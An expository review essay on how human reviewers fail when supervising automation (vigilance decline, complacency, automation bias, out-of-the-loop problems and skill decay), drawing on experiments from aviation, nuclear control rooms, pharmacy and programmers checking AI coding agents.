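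Such an experiment cannot entirely exclude the effects of a long session, since showing 20 targets at a rate of one in 100 takes 2,000 displays. An experiment published by Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969 helps to separate the effect of target frequency from that of time on task. They showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc varied between 2 and 36 per cent. Klein and Feltmate's reanalysis shows that this share had a marked effect on the criterion, while time on task had only a small one. Hit and false-alarm rates were both higher when targets were more common.

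Reporting less readily when targets are rare is not necessarily a mistake. If a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, a person makes the fewest errors by setting the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the share of cases that contain a target. If half of them do, the best c is zero. If one in 100 does and d′ is 2.1, the best c is about 2.2, and a person who follows this rule catches only 13 per cent of targets. In most safety work a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times worse, the best c at one in 100 is zero again, and the person catches about 85 per cent of targets, at the price of querying 15 per cent of the harmless cases. An employer who wants most of the rare errors caught must therefore accept many needless queries. A reviewer whose manager complains about each one will learn to raise fewer.

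The pharmacist's software errs once in 10,000 prescriptions, a rate 100 times lower than the lowest Wolfe and colleagues tested. She may well miss more than 30 per cent of the errors, but we can't tell from their results how many more, and a dangerous prescription is a different kind of target from a picture of a tool.

### Watches with little or no decline

Mackworth's result does not hold for every monitoring job. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) summarised nine experiments on displays that resembled the air-defence systems of the time. In the first, people watched six aircraft symbols for three hours and had to notice when a letter G changed to an F. Unlike a blip, the changed letter stayed on the screen for 20 seconds. People detected practically all the changes. Their responses slowed during a session, usually by less than a second, but did not slow at all in two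 experiments that required a simple decision about each signal. Adams concluded that the decline was no serious threat to most systems of this kind.

A heavier monitoring load can bring the decrement back. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977), 48 students watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours and reported when an aircraft's altitude changed to 999. Students monitoring 16 aircraft slowed down over the session, while those monitoring four or eight did not. The slowing came mainly from the 16-aircraft group's slowest responses, which lengthened from an average of 17 seconds in the first half hour to 23 in the last, suggesting lapses of attention. Even so, the three groups together missed only one of 1,920 signals. Thackray and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the average response to changes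 on a crowded display slowed from 8 to 22 seconds within 100 minutes. That may be too slow for monitoring aircraft, though it would be fast enough for reviewing a prescription.

These experiments are reassuring about obvious, lasting signals that come every few minutes, but they provide little evidence about a plausible error that appears once in several weeks. People with other tasks besides monitoring also miss more automation failures, but that is due to complacency. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of mammogram readers whose discrimination did not fall with time, and suggest that high stakes may keep people attentive. The stakes were high for the airmen too, so the fact that a mammogram stays in view may matter more.

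The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters make participants keep a pointless watch. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers in automated cars and people in surveillance and military monitoring also get worse at detecting critical events over time. The decline does occur outside the laboratory, but its size depends so much on the task that nobody can apply Mackworth's figures to a reviewer's job without testing them there.

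His figures also don't measure how years of reviewing affect a person. A decline within one watch, which rest can reverse, is not evidence of a decline over years. Adams looked for a cumulative effect by giving people three-hour sessions on nine consecutive days and a tenth session after a week's rest. They slowed down within sessions but not from day to day. With more than 30 symbols to watch, they became faster until about the seventh day. Ten sessions are too few to rule out a slower loss, but a reviewer who misses more at the end of each shift may start the next one as capable as before.

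## Automation complacency, or checking less as a system proves reliable

Automation complacency depends on what a reviewer has come to expect of the system and on what else she has to do. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which develops over a long watch, it can make her miss errors even at the start of a shift.

### Missing failures while busy with other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the aircraft on target by hand, manage its fuel, and monitor an automatic system meant to detect malfunctions, all at the same time. When the automation missed a malfunction, the person had to notice it. The automation caught a consistently high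 share of malfunctions for some people and a consistently low share for others. For the rest, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

People whose automation varied in reliability detected 82 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation had constant reliability detected only 33 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected about 97 per cent of failures, whether or not reliability varied.

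This last result is the best reason to treat complacency and the vigilance decrement as separate. Complacency seems to require both a competing task and a system that behaves the same way all the time. If watching the display had worn people out, they should also have missed many failures when they had nothing else to do. The extra work does not fully explain the missed failures either, because the people with variable automation had the same three tasks and did far better.

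The experiment does not quite show that people check less as reliability rises, because some of those who did badly had automation that was constantly unreliable. The steadiness of the automation's reliability may therefore matter as much as its level, perhaps because changes in reliability remind people to check. The automation also failed many times in a session, whereas a hospital pharmacist with good software may go weeks without seeing a failure.

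Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to her situation by letting the automation fail only once. People who had all three tasks were worse at detecting this failure than they were at detecting engine malfunctions when they controlled the engines manually. More of them caught the failure when it came early in the session than when it came late. Time on task therefore matters here too, so someone who misses a single late failure may have been complacent, inattentive after a long watch, or both.

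*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The evidence includes studies of pilots and air traffic controllers. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, experienced controllers were less likely to notice that two aircraft were on course to come too close when an automated aid failed to warn them than when they had no aid.

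### Following a wrong recommendation

Many automated systems also recommend what the reviewer should do. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. The term now appears in law, including the EU's AI Act. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A pharmacist makes an omission error if she lets a dangerous dose through because the software raised no alert, and a commission error if she changes a correct dose on the software's recommendation.

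Complacency describes how little a person monitors, while automation bias describes how a recommendation affects her decision. The two often occur together, as when someone accepts a diagnosis without checking it. But a person shows automation bias without complacency if she checks everything and follows the recommendation even after finding that the evidence contradicts it.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid showed them where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made better decisions with either aid than without one when the aid was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm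 was greater when the aid recommended a response, possibly because it left pilots less to work out.

### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone who is steering and managing fuel cannot watch the engine display all the time, so even with the best possible schedule she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails. In their view, it is rational to check a reliable system rarely, so a researcher who wants to show complacency must first work out how often people should look and then show that they look less often. Detection rates alone, such as the 33 per cent in the 1993 experiment, cannot show this.

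The safety researcher Sidney Dekker considers "complacency" a folk label, an everyday word that sounds like an explanation. If an investigator infers that a pilot was complacent because she missed a failure, and then says she missed it because she was complacent, the reasoning is circular. This criticism is fair to many accident reports, but it does not apply to a study that measures how much people check separately from what they miss.

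*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* used a model to calculate the most efficient way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability alone did not justify checking it less. Applied to existing data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Their poor start may have been due to inexperience with the simulation.

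In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking more directly. As Manzey and his later colleagues describe it, participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the fault. Participants could confirm the diagnosis from tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, which let the researchers record what they opened before accepting a diagnosis. Participants opened fewer readings than they needed to confirm it. About one in five accepted a false diagnosis, and these people had generally checked less than the others.

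This method answers Dekker's criticism, because it can identify a complacent person even if the aid never fails. It only partly answers Moray and Inagaki's, because the list of readings defines a complete check, which may not be worth the time it takes. To judge whether it is, the researchers would need to know how much harm a wrong repair does and what else the participants could have done with that time.

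Manzey and colleagues then found that people can cut back on checking quite sensibly. They trained 56 engineering students on the same kind of simulation and divided them into four groups. One group had an aid that only named the fault, the second had one that also listed the actions to take, the third had one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed, and the fourth had no aid. The students with an aid were told that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly over two hours, then gave one false diagnosis.

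As the session went on, the students with an aid opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, but they kept opening about 93.5 per cent of the necessary ones. They were slightly less thorough when a check took more work. For the hardest faults, they had to intervene in the system and watch the result, and students whose aid did everything for them tended to skip this step. On the whole, though, the students had learnt to drop the checks that added least, as Moray and Inagaki would expect of rational people.

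Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted the false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. Only seven of the 18 had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened all the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

The time students spent on each reading suggests why. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, and cite a 1997 experiment by Duley and colleagues that found a similar effect in another monitoring task. In a simulator study, some pilots also looked at the display showing the current autopilot mode and still acted as if the autopilot were in a different mode.

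Timing alone cannot prove what a student was thinking, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis and asked the student what they had just seen. The results suggested that people made commission errors in three ways: some had not opened all the readings, some had opened them without taking them in, and some could report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway.

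A record of what a reviewer opened is therefore poor evidence of careful checking. The pharmacist may have stopped reading the kidney results even if the hospital's software logs show that she opened them for every patient.

These students were still better off with the aid than without it. Those who worked alone got about 9 per cent of diagnoses wrong, which is one or two of the first 18 faults. Those with an aid got almost all 18 right, then had a 43 per cent chance of getting the last fault wrong. If they had kept accepting 43 per cent of false diagnoses, the aid would have had to be wrong about one time in five before it did more harm than good. Automation bias alone therefore doesn't justify removing the automation, though it is a reason to expect less from the human check.

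Manzey and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues that seems to contradict their result, because people with the most automated aid spent more time checking it. But that aid gave people a fixed period to veto its plan before it acted, so accepting the plan quickly saved no time. In the 2012 experiment, the repair began as soon as the student confirmed, and students with the most automated aid took 21 seconds per fault, compared with about 28 for the others. The studies differ in other ways too, but it is plausible that people check more when they have to wait anyway.

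### What people learn from a failure

Manzey and colleagues describe two feedback loops that affect how much people check an automated system. Each correct recommendation raises trust a little and makes checking seem less necessary, and as long as no harm follows, people learn that they can skip checks without consequence. A failure has the opposite effect, so it should make people check more. The researchers' second experiment indicated that failures change people's behaviour more strongly than successes do.

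This is one basis for the claim that people handle the first failure after a faultless run especially badly and later ones better. Researchers dispute how general this first-failure effect is. People in the 1993 experiment kept missing failures when the automation failed repeatedly, so poor detection is not limited to the first failure. People also learn little from a first failure if they miss it.

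Trainers can reduce complacency by letting trainees see the automation fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this by exposing some participants to rare failures of an automated diagnostic aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had never seen it fail, although the training did not remove complacency completely. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, unless "prevent" means "eliminate".

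Experiencing one kind of automation failure can make people more careful about that kind alone. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested 24 people on a similar simulation. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed faults later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they accepted the aid's diagnoses as readily as the others and made as many commission errors. Three-quarters of all participants accepted a false diagnosis.

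Someone who trains reviewers therefore has to know in advance how the system will fail. A pharmacist who has practised catching errors that the software failed to flag may check prescriptions without an alert more carefully, but still accept a wrong dose that the software recommends.

### What a check is worth

The rational-monitoring objection becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose a check costs $10 of a reviewer's time, a missed error costs $5,000, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. If p is the system's error rate, q the share of errors that a check catches, and L the loss from a missed error, the value of a check is

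V = p × q × L

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a check is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40, four times what it costs. At 0.01 per cent, it is worth 40 cents.

| Error rate | Value of a check | Gain or loss after paying $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40.00 | +$30.00 |
| 0.25% | $10.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.01% | $0.40 | −$9.60 |

When the error rate is below 0.25 per cent, each check costs this employer more than it saves on average. At 0.01 per cent, she would pay $100,000 to check 10,000 cases and avoid an expected loss of $4,000. If that money could prevent more harm elsewhere, insisting on these checks would make people less safe.

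The reviewer may do better by checking selectively, but only if she knows where the errors are likely to be. Suppose half of the errors at the lowest rate fall among the 1 per cent of prescriptions with an unusual combination of drugs. The error rate in this group is then 0.5 per cent, so a check there is worth $20, compared with 40 cents for the average check. She would be following the best policy if she checked only this group, though an observer who counted checks would see her drop 99 per cent of them and might call her complacent.

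She also has to know the error rate, which takes more evidence than people usually wait for. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.25 per cent, she would have to check about 1,500 prescriptions without catching an error. At 200 prescriptions a day, that takes a week and a half. The students in the 2012 experiment had seen only 18 correct diagnoses in the main session before the false one. An aid that was wrong one time in seven would have a 6 per cent chance of producing such a run. The students had been told that the aid was highly reliable, but their own experience was weak evidence that they could safely check less.

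Even with the right error rate, the model leaves out who bears the costs. The pharmacist uses her own limited time to check, while the patient and the hospital bear most of the loss if she misses an error. Suppose she bears the full $10 cost of a check, because she has a daily quota to meet, but only $50 of the $5,000 loss. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the check is worth $40 to everyone together but only 40 cents to her, so she will skip it, which is rational from her point of view. Moray and Inagaki's standard therefore needs to specify whose costs count. Rules that hold reviewers accountable are meant to shift some of the loss back to them.

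The model also treats the pharmacist's 80 per cent catch rate as fixed, although checking helps maintain it. Suppose she stops checking for some years because the software errs in only 0.01 per cent of cases, and by the end she would catch only 20 per cent of errors. An update then raises the error rate to 1 per cent. At that rate, a check would have been worth $40 with her earlier skill, but it is now worth $10, which barely covers its cost. The decision to stop saved $9.60 per case and looked correct until the update, but a proper calculation would have included the value of some of those checks as practice.

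Checks also reveal when the error rate has changed. Suppose the hospital keeps checking a random 100 of every 10,000 prescriptions, at a cost of $1,000. If an update raises the error rate to 1 per cent, these checks have a 55 per cent chance of catching at least one error in the next 10,000 cases. Without them, the hospital would learn of the problem only after somebody was harmed and a doctor traced the harm to the software. Until then, errors would cost it about $500,000 per 10,000 cases. The errors that the checks are expected to catch in normal times would not by themselves justify the $1,000.

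A modest number of checks can maintain a reviewer's skill or reveal a change in the system's reliability, so checking everything is still unnecessary. An employer can choose those checks deliberately. A reviewer who drifts into checking less may end up doing the right number, but only by chance.

### Programmers who supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents decide many times a day whether to check an agent's work, because it can produce more than they could examine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, then ran an experiment with 36 people who programmed with a coding agent.

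The interviews support both sides of the argument about rationality. Several people said they checked important work and let trivial work pass, which is rational under the cost model. One described a change that came with experience: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew he was not checking enough and called it "more of a discipline problem". But some could not have weighed the consequences of skipping a check, because they noticed only afterwards that they had accepted something without evaluating it, for instance when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

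The experiment is more informative than the interviews, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with an error that made the automatic tests fail for another, and code with an error that the tests missed for the remaining one. The researchers told participants in advance that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

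Participants fixed only 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent errors with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did more than run the required tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the extra check was too general to help in 23 cases, such as when participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the error. They recognised the error in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two other attempts succeeded in other ways.

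One task shows why general checks fail. The agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could run the supplied example, see the expected total and reasonably think that she had tested the program. To expose the error, she had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero. The five cases in which participants produced the decisive evidence but did not recognise it resemble those of the students who opened the right readings and still accepted the false diagnosis.

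Much of this was probably not complacency. Four of the agent's six answers were wrong, so no participant saw a long run of successes that could have built trust. Skill seems to have mattered more. The seven participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent errors, compared with 17 per cent for the six beginners, although these groups are small. How often participants used AI agents in everyday life made no measurable difference, though frequent users should have done worse if habitual use had made them complacent.

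Effort still played a part. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and fixing an error takes time, so this does not prove that spending longer would have helped them catch the errors they missed. One participant said that the tasks had felt unimportant and that she would check more if the stakes were high. Her low effort was a choice, but a laboratory study can hardly show whether she would check more at work.

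Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent errors in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions had fared. They went beyond the required tests about equally often in both rounds, in 92 per cent of cases and then 91 per cent, but their later checks were better aimed and they were better at recognising what the results meant. The comparison does not separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, but it suggests that feedback can improve checks without making them more frequent.

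A visible failure had at most a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may have been enough to undo the warning, though Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. The second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better on silent errors after a visible failure than before one.

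Anthropic's 2026 usage records for its coding agent, Claude Code, show that as users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each step and also interrupt it more often while it works. Usage records can follow people over months of working with an agent, which neither the interviews nor the experiment did.

The first change looks like complacency, but neglect alone does not explain the second, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users may have replaced routine approvals with watching for signs of trouble, a move from what Baum and Laux call a gate to what they call a switch. This could be an improvement if most approvals were nearly automatic anyway, because it frees attention for the steps that matter.

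Neglect could also lead to more interruptions. A user who has turned approvals off can no longer refuse a bad step before it runs and has to interrupt the agent instead, so her interruptions would rise even if she caught fewer errors than before. She might also interrupt only when the agent is slow or obviously stuck, and miss a plausible mistake like the ignored refunds. Experienced users may also differ from beginners because people who had bad results with the agent stopped using it.

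To distinguish neglect from a change of strategy, a researcher would need to know which errors users let through, which a count of approvals and interruptions does not show. The researcher could get a much better answer by planting silent errors in the same users' work in their first week and again after several months. If the users later caught as many serious errors with fewer checks, they would have become more efficient. If they caught fewer, the researcher would still need to ask whether the time saved was worth the damage.

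## Process operators and the loss of a current picture of the plant

An operator who has been filling a tank by hand sees that it is 70 per cent full. She opened the inlet valve ten minutes ago and the level has risen by two percentage points a minute since then, so she knows that the tank will overflow in 15 minutes unless she acts. In the next control room, an automatic controller has been filling an identical tank at the same rate while a second operator watched. When the controller fails, the second operator also sees that her tank is 70 per cent full, but she still has to find out how fast the level is rising, which valves are open and what the controller was about to do. If this takes her ten minutes, she has five minutes left to prevent an overflow.

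The watching operator has an out-of-the-loop problem, meaning she takes over slowly or badly because she no longer knows the current state of the system. A real plant has far more readings than one tank, and many of them affect each other. Good displays help. A graph of the past hour would show her at once how fast the tank's level was rising, but not necessarily the controller's goal or the corrections it had already made.

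An operator who has lost her current picture of the plant may be as skilled as ever. The operators in Bainbridge's account who came to work early were building such a picture, and a few minutes of involvement can restore it. A plant manager could therefore tell this problem apart from skill decay by having a colleague brief the operator, or by letting her run the process by hand for a while, before she has to deal with a fault. If she then does as well as she did before the automation arrived, she had lost only her picture of the plant. If she still overcorrects or chooses the wrong valve, she has lost skill that a briefing will not restore. Course slides from NASA similarly list failure to notice a fault, failure to understand it and de-skilling as separate reasons why people cope badly when automation fails.

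### Why watching is not enough

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for a person's knowledge of what is happening in a process, what it means and where it is heading. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured it in an experiment reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The five arrangements ranged from the students deciding everything themselves to the system deciding everything. In between, the system advised them, acted once they agreed, or acted unless they objected. Then the system failed and the students had to carry on without it.

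Students with more automation had lower situation awareness, and low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Their awareness fell less when they kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route must work out what the facts imply, while someone who watches a program choose can see the same facts without doing so. The NASA slides connect this to the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better after producing them oneself.

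This process differs from complacency, which seems to require a competing task. Endsley and Kiris's students had no other task, so competition for their attention cannot explain why they knew less. An operator could watch her screens conscientiously for a whole shift and still be slow to take over.

### Better routine performance, worse takeover

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014 on how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. They divided work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one of these stages or takes over a later one. In the control room, a program that closes a valve is more automated than one that recommends closing it, which is more automated than one that only reports a leak.

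For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated how well the rankings agreed. The measure they used, Kendall's τ, is in its simplest form

τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of systems, C the number of pairs in which the more automated system has the higher score, and D the number in which it has the lower score. Four systems make six pairs. If the more automated system scores higher in five of them and lower in one, τ is 4/6, or 0.67.

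| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to make routine work better and less demanding, but people did worse when they suddenly lost it. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

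The results behind these averages vary widely. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a τ of −0.84 for both awareness and takeover. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a later experiment on a dynamic control task, found that awareness rose with automation (+0.60) and takeover hardly changed. Kendall's τ also measures only how consistently results rise or fall, not by how much. It could be −1 whether the operators with the most automation took a second longer to close a valve or an hour longer.

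The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people have to work out what the information means when they choose the action themselves. However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group. The −0.90 result is a good reason to investigate this boundary further, but two similar experiments cannot establish it for plants in general.

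Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought benefits without drawbacks. They recommended that operators keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it would be a serious concern if they took over poorly from the automation.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning have spent years studying operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms, and they doubt that the lumberjack effect applies there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used anyone other than students. Only one of the nine experiments that measured takeover tested professionals, who were air traffic controllers, and the meta-analysis scored that experiment as showing no effect.

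*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room. The crews tested the system that relieves excess pressure, using computerised procedures with four degrees of automation, the lowest of them manual. During the tests, a valve failed. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse, their workload did not fall, and their situation awareness rose.

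Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, four of the researchers behind the lumberjack effect, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed while the computerised procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation might help more.

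Skraaning and Jamieson answered in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that such a definition of failure is too narrow, citing three aviation incidents. In real accidents, automation often works as designed but acts on bad information from a faulty part. In the 2009 Amsterdam crash, for example, the automatic throttle reduced power because an altimeter gave a false reading. They are right that experiments should include such failures. But the valve test shows only how well crews find a fault in the plant while their aid is running, so it provides no evidence about how they would cope without it.

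The rise in awareness scores is weak evidence that automation gave the crews a better current picture of the plant. The crews had to judge which of the plant's readings were important, and Wickens and colleagues note that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The answers may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant, which a licensed operator has before the test begins.

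The crews themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a conference presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), this trend was clearly significant, while the rise in awareness was at the conventional limit of significance (p = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance had not declined, but eight crews are too few to rule out a decline. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations.

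Their other studies don't fill the gap. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track, found 17 probable cases and gave them to experts for review. They concluded that the expected losses had not occurred, but the study was exploratory and was not designed to compare high automation with low. In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness or the handling of failures. Most participants were engineers, who worked alone and could ignore the procedures.

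In an experiment on automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants, Tao (2021) found that a high degree of automation improved performance and lowered mental workload but reduced situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the laboratory evidence does not justify confident predictions about professional crews, but these crews could still be vulnerable. Wickens and colleagues also regard the question as open.

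### What differs between students and crews

Most of the student experiments used a microworld, a simplified simulation that people can learn in a few hours, so a student who has to take over knows little about the process. A licensed operator has years of experience with the process and may be able to infer its state from a few readings. She also works in a crew, and a colleague who has kept track can tell her what she missed. Both differences should make the out-of-the-loop problem smaller for professionals.

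Other differences make a simulator session easier than a real shift. Crews in an experiment expect something to go wrong, especially if the previous scenario involved a stuck valve. At work they might watch a stable plant for months. A simulator study with professionals can therefore underestimate the problem for much the same reason that a student study can overestimate it.

The displays might also have protected the crews by showing clearly what the automation was doing, but they are not an obvious explanation for the disputed experiment's result. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that such displays helped operators when automation controlled single components. It did not find this benefit again when automation carried out whole procedures, which were the subject of the disputed experiment.

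Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple systems, so researchers cannot use experiments on simple systems to predict what happens in complex plants. They also question whether "degree of automation" means much in a real plant, where many automatic devices work at once. When they tried to check how experts had ranked six realistic scenarios in a 1998 study, they could justify almost any ranking by choosing a different formula. Several airlines similarly dropped a strict hierarchy of automation levels they had taught pilots, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that fit no single scale.

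This is a serious problem for a designer who wants to look up the right level of automation in a table. It matters less for the narrower claim that people who stop making decisions about a process know less about its current state. A researcher can test that claim by changing one function at a time, without ranking whole plants.

Researchers can also test directly how closely novices resemble professionals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored three experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks. It then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A study of how operators take over from automation could use the same design but make the automation fail.

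### Evidence from working plants

Accident investigations show that operators sometimes have a badly mistaken picture of a process, but rarely show that automation caused it. The alarm failure at FirstEnergy in 2003 could also have misled operators who were more involved, and the operators at Marshall misdiagnosed the ruptured pipeline while running the pumps themselves. Before the Macondo oil well blew out in 2010, the drilling crew misread pressure tests they were carrying out. Because people can lose track of a process they are actively controlling, an investigator can't attribute poor awareness to automation without knowing how often it occurs in similar plants with less automation.

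Operators' own reports are more direct evidence, because operators can compare how different arrangements feel. The ratings from the eight nuclear crews come closest to this, but they cover a few simulator sessions, not years at work. Operators may also not notice that their picture of the plant is out of date, so a survey could understate the problem.

Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 articles from a leading journal on people and machines. They list loss of process knowledge through inactivity among the long-term effects of successful automation. They also ask how far findings about power plants and aircraft apply to office work, since much of that research deals with manual tasks in emergencies. That probably depends on whether the reviewer needs to know the work's history. A pharmacist has little to reconstruct because each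 prescription starts afresh, but a programmer who takes over an AI agent's half-finished work is in much the same position as the operator with the tank.

None of this evidence comes from following the same operators over time. It supports the claim that people who watch a process often know less about its current state than people who control it, but it does not show that they take over more slowly after ten years of automation than after one. The loss of a current picture may not build up, because operators form a new picture every shift. But if their knowledge of the plant fades over the years, they may need longer to form that picture, perhaps 20 minutes instead of 10.

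Nuclear companies could test whether operators are losing their current picture of the plant or their skills, because their crews already train regularly in simulators. They may soon have more reason to do so, as *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes economic pressure to automate more in the advanced reactors now approaching deployment. A company could give the same crews an unannounced takeover in the simulator every year, and brief half of them on the state of the plant just before it. If only the crews without a briefing became slower over the years, they would be taking longer to form a picture of the plant. If the briefed crews became slower too, the crews' skills would probably be fading.

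## Skill decay from disuse, and the evidence from airline pilots

An operator who knows exactly what a plant is doing can still handle a fault badly if she lacks the skill. She may have lost it through disuse (skill decay) or never acquired it because automation did the work (never-skilling). A researcher cannot tell which from a test today without knowing what she could do before.

### How fast unused skills fade

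Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from about 50 articles. In the typical study, researchers trained people, tested them, left them without practice for a time, and tested them again. The size of the change is

d = (average score after the gap − average score after training) / standard deviation

If d is −1, the average person now performs worse than 84 per cent of the group did at the end of training.

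In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) repeated the analysis with studies from the same period, but included only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. The table shows his accuracy results next to the original ones, with the number of results in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, movement skills |
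|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

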